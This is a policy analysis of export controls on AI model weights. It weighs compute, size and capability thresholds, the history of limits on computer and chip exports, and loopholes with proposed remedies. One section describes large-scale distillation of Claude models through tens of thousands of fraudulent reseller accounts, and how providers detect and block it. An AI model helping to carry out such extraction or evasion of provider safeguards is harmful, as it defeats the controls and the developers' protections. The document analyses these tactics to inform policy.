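The same is true of cyber tools, although people mostly use general models for this work. In tests that Anthropic published after the June order, Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit code that had alarmed officials when Fable 5 wrote it. Epoch AI scores Haiku 4.5 at 142.9 and Fable 5 at 161, a larger gap than between any two models in the table above. Haiku 4.5 is not as dangerous as Fable 5, which can do much that Haiku 4.5 cannot, but a general score does not establish whether a model can do a particular harmful task.

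A rule can instead control items by what they do. BIS's 2020 control on satellite-image software worked this way and set no minimum size. But officials then have to know which functions to list, and describe them narrowly enough that a university course on image recognition does not need a licence.

### Testing for the danger itself

The most direct method is to test models for dangerous abilities. A model that can take over a company network by itself is dangerous regardless of how many weights it has or how efficiently its developer trained it. A threshold based on harm also goes out of date more slowly than the others, because a successful attack does as much damage next year as this year.

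The main weakness is that a test can prove that an ability exists but cannot prove that it does not. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 percent, the chance of seeing no success at all in ten attempts was

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so the testers would have missed the ability about one time in three. With 30 attempts the chance falls to about 4 percent. An attacker who can afford to fail will simply keep trying, so a rule of this kind should specify the number of attempts and the computing budget, and count rare successes.

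Testers also need the model itself, preferably without its safeguards, and people who know how to get the best out of it. A foreign developer can refuse to provide the model. A realistic biology test might involve laboratory work or classified knowledge, so few organisations could run one or would publish the results. Testing also has to wait until the model exists, long after the developer has committed its budget.

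These costs are a good reason to use a cheap measure to decide which models to test. The EU's AI Act does roughly this. According to Caputo, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. He expects officials to rely on the compute threshold anyway, because it gives them a clear cut-off and they have limited staff.

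Experts disagree about how much regulators should rely on a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* cites scholars who accept thresholds as a practical tool if regulators also evaluate models and monitor them after release. The evidence above supports Hooker if the threshold alone decides which models are exempt. It is a weaker objection to using a threshold to choose which models to test, provided that regulators set it low and add separate triggers for biology, chemistry and hacking.

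### Comparing with the best published model

The floating threshold in the 2025 rule compared closed models with the best model with published weights by the number of computing operations used to train them, so it had most of the same problems as a fixed compute threshold. A regulator could instead compare the models' abilities directly.

In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, with a score of 152.7. A rule exempting models no stronger than that would have covered Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which scored just under 150, but not Claude Fable 5, which scored 161. GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 153.4, but the uncertainty ranges were about ten points wide, so nobody could tell whether either was really stronger than GLM-5.2. A rule would have to specify whether such models are exempt, for instance by exempting any model within three points of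 the best open-weight one. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the problem will recur, because the average gap between the best open and closed models since January 2026 was only 8 points.

The answer also depends on which ability is measured. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by more in hacking than in general ability, so a closed model that matches the best open-weight model on a general index may still be better at hacking. If a control is meant to prevent cyberattacks, officials should compare models' hacking skills, and exempt a closed model only if it is no better than open-weight models at any ability that worries them.

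China would get different results from the United States if it applied such a rule to its own models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. Hardly any Chinese model would need control if the rule compared it with the best closed American model, but each one that set a new record among downloadable models would need control if the rule used the best of those instead, because the previous record-holder is usually Chinese as well.

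### The precedent of computer exports

The United States has already tried to control a fast-improving technology with a single performance number. From the early 1990s it rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A reform that took effect in January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers, the third of which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Without an individual licence, civilian buyers in those countries could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers up to 2,000.

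| Announcement | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

After leaving the limit unchanged for more than three years, the government raised it five times in two and a half years, multiplying it by 27 in total. Ordinary computers had become powerful enough to reach it. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under export controls. Congress slowed some of the changes by requiring the president to give six months' notice before raising a related limit.

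GAO reviewed the system repeatedly. In 1998 it examined the 1995 decision and found that the government had relied on a study with little empirical evidence that such computers were available from foreign suppliers or beyond control. American companies dominated foreign sales and faced limited foreign competition.

In its December 2000 report, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, GAO noted that buyers could link many small computers, each below the limit, into a cluster as powerful as a machine that needed a licence. GAO also judged MTOPS out of date and no longer a valid basis for control. In 2002 it found that the administration had not adequately justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

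BIS replaced the measure in 2006 with adjusted peak performance, which gives more weight to processors designed for scientific calculation. Even with this better measure, BIS has had to raise the limit from its initial 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor) to 70.

BIS had learned something from this by the time it wrote the 2025 rule. For chips, it published a schedule that would have raised the limit on how much computing power an approved company could install in a middle-tier country eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The aim was to keep the limit about 12 months behind the largest clusters, and companies could have planned around the schedule. BIS set no such schedule for the control on model weights and relied on the floating threshold.

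MTOPS rated a single machine, although users cared about the computing power they could assemble by clustering several. Training compute has much the same flaw as a measure of AI models, because it doesn't account for what users can get from a model file with enough attempts. One difference is that officials only ever had to raise the computer limits, but they may have to lower a compute limit for models as algorithms improve.

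*Building on the Basics* (1995), the study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart behind the 1996 reform, offered a test that still applies, although GAO criticized its evidence. A control threshold makes sense only if it is above the capability foreign buyers can get anyway and below the capability a dangerous use requires. Once foreign buyers can get enough capability for that use, no threshold can prevent it. GLM-5.3 may already have brought AI to that point for attacks on small, badly protected networks. A threshold could still work for attacks that only the best closed models can carry out, and officials would have to find it by testing whether models can carry out those attacks.

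## How can exemptions be exploited, and what would close the gaps?

Exporters have a reason to make their models qualify for an exemption, and often this is harmless. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to keep, for example, has done what an open-weight exemption requires. An exemption has a gap if a company can satisfy its wording while a buyer still gets the capability that the regulator wanted to withhold.

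Most of the gaps in rules on AI models are hypothetical so far, because BIS never enforced the January 2025 rule and China's new catalogue is still a draft. The two exceptions are large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers), which American companies and agencies have described, and the AI agent company Manus, which moved from China to Singapore before agreeing to sell itself to Meta. The best-documented example of a company designing a product to stay below a control threshold involves chips.

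### Nvidia's chips for China

BIS's first chip controls, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it reached two limits at once. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. The other was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both. About a month later Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, which had the same processing performance but slower links. It later did the same with the H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. Nvidia's specifications give these figures:

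| Chip | Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Processing performance | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Exempt | Licence needed |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | Exempt | Licence needed |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Did not exist | Exempt |

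The limit on links made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But engineers could work around slower links. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report describes training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips needed a licence. A chip now needed one if its performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip was also very dense, meaning that it packed a lot of performance into a small area. The density test stopped makers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS also created a second band for somewhat weaker chips, many of which exporters could send to China without a licence if they notified BIS 25 days in advance. BIS later asked exporters to report whether the buyer would combine the chips into a cluster.

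Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368. The second band began at 2,400 for chips of its density, so the H20 needed neither a licence nor a notification. Its memory was faster than the H100's (4.0 terabytes per second versus 3.35), and memory speed often matters more than raw performance when a trained model generates long answers. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or link speed, which meant Nvidia could not avoid the control by renaming the chip. BIS started granting licences for the H20 that August.

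BIS took a year to close the first gap and another 18 months to close the second. Both times, Nvidia gave up the feature that the rule measured and kept one that its customers needed. A model developer could similarly get around a limit on the number of weights by training a smaller model for longer, or a limit on training compute by letting the model compute for longer when it answers.

The incentive is weaker for models, though. Nvidia earned its money in China by shipping chips, but the developer of a closed-weight model can serve foreign customers through an API. Neither the January 2025 rule nor the Chinese draft restricts that, so the developer loses relatively little if it cannot export the weights.

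Mistakes in a rule on models would be harder to correct than mistakes in a rule on chips. The 2023 revision stopped further shipments of the A800 and H800, and the chips already in China had limited computing capacity. If a regulator tightens a limit after an exempt model has gone abroad, the recipient may already have made as many copies as it wants.

### Models built to fit under a line

China's proposed limit of 2 trillion weights is easy to avoid because developers choose how many weights their models have. In late November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, a developer could stay far below the limit and lose little capability.

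There is no evidence that Z.ai kept GLM-5.4 small to avoid a licence. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, and it has designed its next model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, well above the limit. Staying below the limit could spare it a licence for an open release. But the Commerce Ministry has promised to make such licences automatic and has not yet explained the procedure, so it is unclear how much a developer would gain by avoiding one. Nobody has documented a developer stopping just short of 10^26 operations either.

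The Chinese draft makes this kind of design harder because it has alternative tests, so a model below the size limit can still be covered if it ranks in the world's top ten. Another remedy could be a notification band like the one BIS uses for chips. A developer whose model came within half of a limit would have to notify the regulator 25 days before exporting the weights, which would give officials time to test the model or require a licence by letter. Honest developers would face delays and paperwork. If the band began at 1 trillion weights, it would cover many more Chinese models than the draft does, including some that are not especially capable.

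### Splitting the training

A developer could also try to keep each training run below the threshold and combine the results. The January 2025 rule covered the simplest version of this by counting all the training behind a set of weights. Two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model therefore came to 1.2 × 10^26, even if different companies carried them out. But the second company could calculate the total only if the first disclosed its figure, and developers often keep these figures secret.

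BIS had dealt with a similar problem for chips. License Exception LPP let a buyer in most countries receive up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s each year. To stop a buyer from getting that amount from each of several sellers, BIS counted shipments from all sellers toward one limit and required the buyer to certify that it was still within it.

A rule on models could likewise require a company that passes weights to another company to include a statement of total training compute. Developers would have to reveal a number their competitors would like to know, and a small firm could not export its fine-tuned version until its supplier had provided the statement. The rule could spare most small firms by requiring statements only for models trained with more than, say, 10^25 operations.

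The rule also did not address products made of several models. A company might separately train a dozen specialised models, each below the threshold, and sell them with software that sends each request to the right one. Companies already combine models for ordinary reasons, and there is no sign of anyone doing so to avoid a control. A clause could count models as one if a company designed them to work as a single product. It would need to exclude unrelated parts, or it would also count the speech recogniser and translator in a phone assistant as one model.

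Training on synthetic data raises a similar problem. BIS added the compute of the model that wrote the data only if that model's unpublished output accounted for more than a tenth of the training. Different versions of one model counted as one model. The text is less clear about a developer that uses a dozen unrelated models for 8 percent each. One sentence refers to a "single" model, but a later sentence about data from several models can be read as adding their shares together. BIS could have settled this by saying that shares add up. That would burden developers who buy mixed data sets and do not know which model wrote what. A developer could also avoid the count entirely by publishing the data.

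### Repeated additions to a published model

The January 2025 rule let companies add a limited amount of training to a published model and keep the result private. The limit covered only training added to the published version, so publishing a new version reset it.

Wren, the imaginary open-weight model discussed earlier, took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A company building on Wren wants a private model with a total of 1.5 × 10^26, so it must add 6 × 10^25, more than twice the allowance of 2.5 × 10^25. But if the company publishes one version after the first 2.5 × 10^25 added operations and another after the next 2.5 × 10^25, its private model is only 10^25 operations beyond the last published version and needs no licence.

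This gap is smaller than it looks. If both publications are genuine, everyone else can download a model only one short step behind the private one. The private part never exceeds the allowance, which is all BIS promised to exempt.

The size of the allowance is a bigger weakness, because a small amount of training can add a lot of ability. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations in total, less than a sixth of what the rule would have let a company add in private. The obvious remedy is to reduce the allowance for training that targets dangerous abilities, such as hacking. But security companies that fine-tune models to find and fix flaws would then need licences, and they are among those BIS wanted to help.

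A chain of private additions would be worse. If one company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to Wren and sends the weights abroad without publishing them, and the recipient adds another 2 × 10^25, each has stayed within the limit. The sensible reading of the rule is that the additions count together, but the text does not make this explicit. Adding a sentence that counts all training since the last published version, regardless of who did it, would fix this. Each company in the chain would have to keep records and pass them on.

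### Publishing a model to free others

Under the January 2025 rule, releasing a strong open-weight model could lift the control on weaker closed models. A company or a foreign government might therefore publish a model for that purpose.

The leading open releases since then would probably not have raised the compute threshold. It would have risen only if matching the best published model took more than 10^26 operations, the level at which the control began, using the best published methods. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To the extent that DeepSeek has published its methods, others could match that model with a tenth of the threshold compute.

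A rule that compared abilities directly would measure risk better, but it would be easier to exploit with this tactic. Each time a published model set a new record, some closed models would become exempt. Chinese developers set most of those records, so their releases would in effect raise the American threshold. The Chinese draft would require a licence from Beijing for the first release of a restricted model, even if only an automatic one.

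Even then, neither a company nor a government would gain much from an honest release. To exempt its own closed model, a company would have to publish one at least as good, which customers could then use for free. A business that earns its money elsewhere, for example from chips, would lose less. But if the comparison between models is accurate, the release would exempt only models no better than one anyone can download, as the rule intends.

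The comparison between open and closed models might be inaccurate, because a developer could tune an open-weight model to the benchmarks in the official index. That model could score well on average but still be mediocre at hacking. Closed models that were much better at hacking would then become exempt from the control.

Testing each dangerous ability separately would prevent this. A rule could also say that a release exempts other models only after a government body has tested the released model and announced the result. Developers of weaker closed models would have to wait for that result, probably for weeks, although the British and American testers took less time with Kimi K3.

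A clause telling officials to ignore releases made to lift a control would be a poor alternative. They would have to prove the motive for a release, and if they succeeded, they would be restricting models whose equivalents were already public.

### Publication in name only

A company might claim the exclusion for published material without making the weights fully public. It could approve each download individually, forbid users to redistribute the weights, or post them for an hour and send them to one buyer abroad. The first two approaches probably fail the current US test, for the reasons given in the section on published material. The brief posting is harder to classify because section 734.7 sets no minimum period.

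Nobody has reported a company briefly publishing a model's weights to escape a control on them. But short releases happen, and they can be real publications. In April 2024 a Microsoft team posted the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew them within about a day, explaining that it had missed a required test for toxic output. By then users had copied the weights and posted them elsewhere.

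For models above a capability threshold, BIS could define publication more precisely. It could require that anyone can download the weights without individual approval, that the licence allows redistribution, and that the files stay available for at least 30 days. Officials could check this if publishers had to notify BIS of the web address, as publishers of encryption code once did.

The 30-day condition could do harm in a case like Microsoft's, because a developer that discovered a serious flaw in the first week would have to leave the weights up or lose the exemption. An exception for withdrawals that the developer reports and explains would reduce the problem. The condition on approval would also affect developers who screen downloaders out of caution, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model. They would need a licence to share the weights with foreign recipients, while a less careful developer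 who posted a comparable model for everyone would not.

### Distillation through an API

The January 2025 rule and the Chinese draft do not restrict API access, so a foreign developer can distil a controlled model without receiving its weights. This is the best-documented way to get around a control on models and the hardest to stop by changing an exemption.

Suspicions began early. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company published much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en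 secreto* (2026) sets out by developer:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |

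Some of this traffic came from real customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days and shown them Claude's answers. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), DeepSeek did much the same. Such traffic is presumably harder to recognise than artificial prompts.

These figures come from a company that competes with the accused developers and supports export controls. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denies that they came from distillation. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a model learned from them.

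The best evidence that distillation matters comes from the Business Times, which reports that safeguards against it slowed Moonshot. The newspaper also cites an anonymous source who said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards mostly affect the later training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing power affect the large first training runs.

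On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent a memo accusing Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy had denied the accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

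On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reports that the advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. That seems too strong, because Chan's comments suggest that the biggest models still depend on the developers' own large training runs.

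The memo, the cable and the advisory changed no export rules. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is also sceptical.

Forbidding API access from China would add little by itself. Anthropic already refuses to sell access to customers in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The developers got access through resellers with networks of false accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. An export ban would add legal penalties, but these would be hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou.

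The counting rule for synthetic data would not have helped either. Suppose Alibaba had collected 5,000 tokens from each of its 151 million exchanges and mixed them into a training set of 20 trillion tokens. The share would be

$$\frac{1.51 \times 10^{8} \times 5{,}000}{2 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.038$$

or about 4 percent, well below the 10 percent at which BIS would have started to count Claude's own training compute. The threshold could be lower, but a developer abroad is unlikely to report its use of stolen answers. If it published the finished model, the rule would have exempted the weights anyway. Under a floating threshold based on ability, such a release could even free some American closed models, although probably not the one that supplied the answers, since a distilled model is usually weaker than its source.

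A more useful clause would make the API exemption conditional on safeguards by the provider, such as verifying large customers, looking for signs of bulk extraction across accounts, and sharing findings with other providers. There is some evidence that a determined provider can hinder extraction. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

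These measures also burden honest users. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers had used those routes most often. A student without a company behind her will find these checks harder to pass than a well-funded front company will. Providers also limit how much of a model's reasoning they show, which makes it harder for researchers to study how the model reached an answer. None of these measures work for open-weight models, since anyone can generate answers from a downloaded copy without the developer knowing.

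### Moving the company instead of the model

Export rules apply when technology crosses a border or reaches a foreign recipient. If the people who built it move abroad, or a foreign company buys the developer, the technology may end up abroad without anyone exporting a file in the usual sense.

The main example is Manus, a company founded in China that makes an agent that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. In April 2025 the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million, according to Caixin Global (2026). In July Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. The Decoder's *China investigates Meta's Manus acquisition for export control violations* reports that the founders and core team moved too, leaving the Beijing offices empty. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for at least $2 billion and promised that no Chinese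 owners would remain.

In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry began investigating whether Manus should have obtained an export licence before it moved staff and technology to Singapore and then sold them to Meta. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) reports that by March the authorities had summoned the chief executive and the chief scientist to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April, China's planning agency blocked the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta maintained that the deal complied with the law, but *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the two companies unwound it.

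The International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal* explains that Beijing stopped the sale under foreign investment rules that took effect in 2021, probably the first public use of those rules against an AI acquisition. Beijing did not use export controls, and the case for doing so looked less certain. Jason Jia, a consultant at the law firm Zhong Lun, told Caixin Global that the existing restrictions covered some of Manus's technology, such as its methods for learning users' preferences, but he acknowledged problems of evidence. Tech Brew thought it unclear whether Beijing could block the sale of a company that was no longer in China. Beijing's power over the founders probably mattered more than its legal claim.

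The October draft would close this gap through export law by requiring a company to get permission before a foreigner becomes the owner or actual controller of restricted technology. ChinaTalk says this "effectively codifies the Manus case" and that a company could no longer escape China's reach by moving its headquarters. The rule would burden founders and investors who have ordinary commercial reasons to sell. Foreign investors may pay less for shares in a Chinese start-up if they need a licence to sell it abroad, and engineers may leave China before founding a company instead of after.

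A related weakness in American rules is that a restricted company can buy through a subsidiary in another country. BIS cited credible public reports in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips this way. The Chinese server maker Inspur is a documented case. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023. In March 2025 it added six subsidiaries, some of which had helped the parent get round the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

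For this reason, BIS's rules on advanced chips and the January 2025 rule on weights applied based on where the ultimate parent company was headquartered, regardless of where the subsidiary was. Under the January 2025 rule, moving to Singapore would not have made Manus eligible to receive closed American weights without a licence, because Singapore was not among the 19 favoured destinations. Moving to London might have made it eligible if the parent company had moved as well.

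The next step in evasion is to hide the parent company. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips requires data centres to check whether Chinese state-owned companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese AI companies are already looking for computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. Companies would use the same tactic to evade a rule on model weights. Regulators could require recipients to disclose who ultimately controls them, but front companies would lie, and honest companies with many small shareholders would find the disclosure laborious.

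### Weaknesses, evidence and remedies

| Weakness | Evidence | Remedy | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model fits just under a compute or size limit | Observed for chips; only possible for models | Alternative tests; advance notice for models near the limit | Delay and paperwork for models that are not dangerous |
| Several runs, firms or models share the training | Only possible | Statement of total compute with the weights; count linked models together | Disclosure of trade secrets; small firms depend on suppliers' records |
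| Repeated additions to a published model | Only possible | Count all training since the last published version | Record-keeping for everyone who fine-tunes and passes weights on |
| One release frees weaker closed models | Only possible; leading releases since 2025 would probably not have moved the line | Compare each dangerous ability; wait for official test results | Weeks of delay for developers of weaker closed models |
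| Publication in name only | Not observed as evasion; brief releases have happened | Open download, free redistribution, 30 days' availability | Developers who screen downloaders need licences; faulty weights may stay up longer |
| Distillation through an API | Reported on a large scale in 2026; its effect on models is disputed | Make API access conditional on customer checks and monitoring | Identity checks, more refusals, less visible reasoning |
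| Relocation, sale or use of a subsidiary | Manus for AI; Inspur for blacklisted hardware | Licence for a change of control; test of the ultimate parent | Harder sales and fundraising; laborious ownership checks |

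## Would general authorisations work better than outright exclusions?

Several remedies for loopholes impose duties on exporters, such as giving advance notice or stating total training compute. A government can attach these duties to a general authorisation because the model stays inside the export regime. It can also set a condition for entering an exclusion, as BIS did when it required publishers of encryption code to email it a web address. But once the item is outside the regime, the government can't impose further duties through that regime.

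The difference matters most for weights that stay private. Suppose the Norwegian hospital group from the first section receives Heron's weights under a general authorisation, and a company from an arms-embargoed country then buys the group. The exporting government can see from the exporter's records who has the weights. It can forbid further deliveries, and if the authorisation required deletion after a change of ownership, it can pursue a recipient who kept the files. If the law had excluded Heron, the government might never have known that the group had the weights. In either case, it cannot recall a copy that somebody has already passed on.

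For weights that anyone can download, general authorisations and exclusions differ much less. Nobody can keep a list of recipients or hold them to a security standard, and withdrawing an authorisation affects only the developer's next model. The government also loses less information by excluding these models, since its testers can download them like everyone else. An authorisation can still give officials notice before release and some time to test the model, warn the makers of vulnerable software, or object.

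The United States would have to change its law before a general authorisation could have any effect on open weights, because publishing them needs no licence there now. BIS would have to remove the first release of strong models from the exclusion in section 734.7, much as it did with some files for making guns, and then authorise most of those releases again. That would be a new burden for developers of open-weight models. Developers of closed models would benefit from a general authorisation if they would otherwise need individual licences.

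### The European Union's authorisations

The EU has used general authorisations for dual-use items for years. A British government page, *Union general export authorisations*, lists eight, in force since 9 September 2021. Some cover narrow situations, such as sending equipment abroad for an exhibition. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets out the items, destinations and conditions of use for each. Three of the eight are relevant to how a government might treat models.

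EU001 covers trusted destinations: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. It applies to everything on the EU's dual-use list except especially sensitive items, which are listed separately. The European Commission (2019) issued an earlier version that had the same structure and also required exporters to notify their national authority.

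EU007 lets a company send controlled software and technology to its subsidiaries and sister companies in countries such as Brazil, India and Singapore. The parent company must be based in the EU or an EU001 country. The recipient may use the software and technology only to develop commercial products, and must return and delete them when that work ends or when another company buys the recipient. The exporter needs an internal compliance programme. Like License Exception AIA, EU007 depends on where the parent company is based, but it covers only transfers within one corporate group.

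EU008 covers exports of many encryption products to most of the world, but not to China or Russia. The product must use published or commercial cryptographic standards approved by a recognised standards body, and users must not be able to change the encryption easily. An open-weight model could not meet a similar limit on user changes, because users can retrain it.

National authorities administer all eight authorisations. In Ireland, an exporter registers in the Department of Enterprise's online system and tells the minister in writing that it intends to use the authorisation, according to the department's *Union General Export Authorisation guidance*. It must then keep records and file reports, and it may not supply embargoed countries or weapons-of-mass-destruction programmes. It also puts a code for the authorisation on its customs declaration, a check that would be useless for model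 weights because they usually travel over the internet.

Unlike an exclusion, a general authorisation lets an authority bar an individual exporter from using it if the authority reasonably suspects that the exporter cannot comply. Member states share the names of barred companies, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, so a company cannot avoid the bar by filing its paperwork in another member state.

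The EU can also remove a country from its general authorisations, as it did with Russia through a 2022 regulation, according to the EUR-Lex summary *Dual use export controls*. The Commission adopted the regulation in May, more than two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Separate sanctions had already banned most dual-use exports to Russia in February, but neither measure brought back equipment that was already there.

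### Britain's open general licences

Britain kept the European system after leaving the EU and added to it. Its Export Control Joint Unit publishes open general export licences, each listing items, permitted destinations and conditions. One covers exports of dual-use items to EU member states. Most of these exports needed no licence while Britain was a member. Others cover technology for dual-use items and joint work on cryptography.

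A company normally registers online before using a general licence, then decides for itself whether each export meets the terms. Officials inspect its records later, so a company that misreads the terms may make many unlicensed exports before they do. This is a serious risk if the item is a file that anyone can copy.

Neither the EU nor the UK has used these instruments for general-purpose AI models. The EU's 2025 dual-use list has no entry for the weights of such models, and neither did the UK's list in 2025. A specialised model could still fall under an existing entry. For example, both lists cover software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which gets round a device's defences, so a model built solely to generate or deliver it might need export permission.

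If the EU added advanced model weights to its control list, EU001 would cover them immediately unless lawmakers also added them to its exceptions. A developer in Paris could then send controlled weights to a customer in Tokyo without an individual licence. The developer would not need one to send them to Warsaw either, because the EU controls only a few especially sensitive items when they move between member states.

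### License Exception LPP

The US rule of January 2025 contained a general authorisation for small quantities of chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. It let each recipient obtain chips with up to 26,900,000 units of total processing performance per calendar year, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s. It excluded arms-embargoed countries, Macau, and companies with a parent in any of them.

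The recipient had to certify before the first shipment that it had not used up its yearly allowance and would not pass the chips to a forbidden user. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3,200,000 units, roughly 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS in advance. The recipient had to report when it reached its yearly allowance.

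The regulation treated the ultimate parent company that owned the chips as the recipient, so a group with twenty subsidiaries got one allowance. Exporters had to ship directly to that company, and BIS explained that they could not use the exception for sales through distributors. These rules would have let BIS link each shipment to an owner without reviewing the shipment first.

There is little evidence of how well this would have worked, because BIS never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight report that BIS removed LPP and License Exception AIA in November 2026. The new rule on remote access requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of computing power, or about 760 H100s. WilmerHale point out that LPP had allowed more than twice as much without a licence, although LPP limited chips sent to a buyer and the new threshold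 limits computing power supplied remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still favours conditional exemptions. Morrison Foerster note that it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing, under which exporters must account for the chips entering and leaving each facility. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but waives them for American-owned recipients if the supplier files reports, which WilmerHale say are monthly.

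A yearly quantity limit would be useless for models, but LPP's two levels of notice would still work. BIS wanted paperwork after a small shipment and a warning before a large one. A rule on models could likewise ask for paperwork after the export of a weaker model and a warning before the export of a stronger one.

### Designing an authorisation for models

A government that controlled model weights could authorise everything except a list of sensitive cases, as EU001 does, or authorise only models that meet technical conditions, as EU008 does for encryption products. The first approach suits models better because officials can probably describe a few dangerous abilities more reliably than they can describe every kind of harmless model.

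A developer can choose recipients and destinations only when it delivers a model privately. It can send a file to a bank in Canada and refuse one in Belarus, but it cannot publish weights for Canadians only. An authorisation for open releases therefore has to depend on the model and on what the developer does before publishing.

A government that wants any chance to act on the open release of a strong model needs notice before the release. Notice after the fact is enough for chips, because the exporter can still cancel next month's shipment. Once weights are released, notice only creates a record, because there is no decision left to make.

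A waiting period of a few weeks may be enough for a first check on hacking, since British and American testers published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were out. Preparing defences takes longer. At the baseline values in Commey's model from the section on open-weight models, a 30-day head start would be long enough about 18 percent of the time and a 90-day one about 42 percent, and only if defenders received the model during the wait. BIS's 2025 scheme for approved data-centre operators set a notice period of 180 days before shipments to a new site. That would be far too long for models, because estimates put the gap between the best open and closed models at three to seven months, and an open-weight model could lose most of its value before anyone was allowed to download it.

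Security conditions make sense for private deliveries of models stronger than any public model, but they should loosen as public models catch up. A regional hospital could hardly pass the yearly audits that License Exception AIA required, and there is no reason to require them if a better model is free to download.

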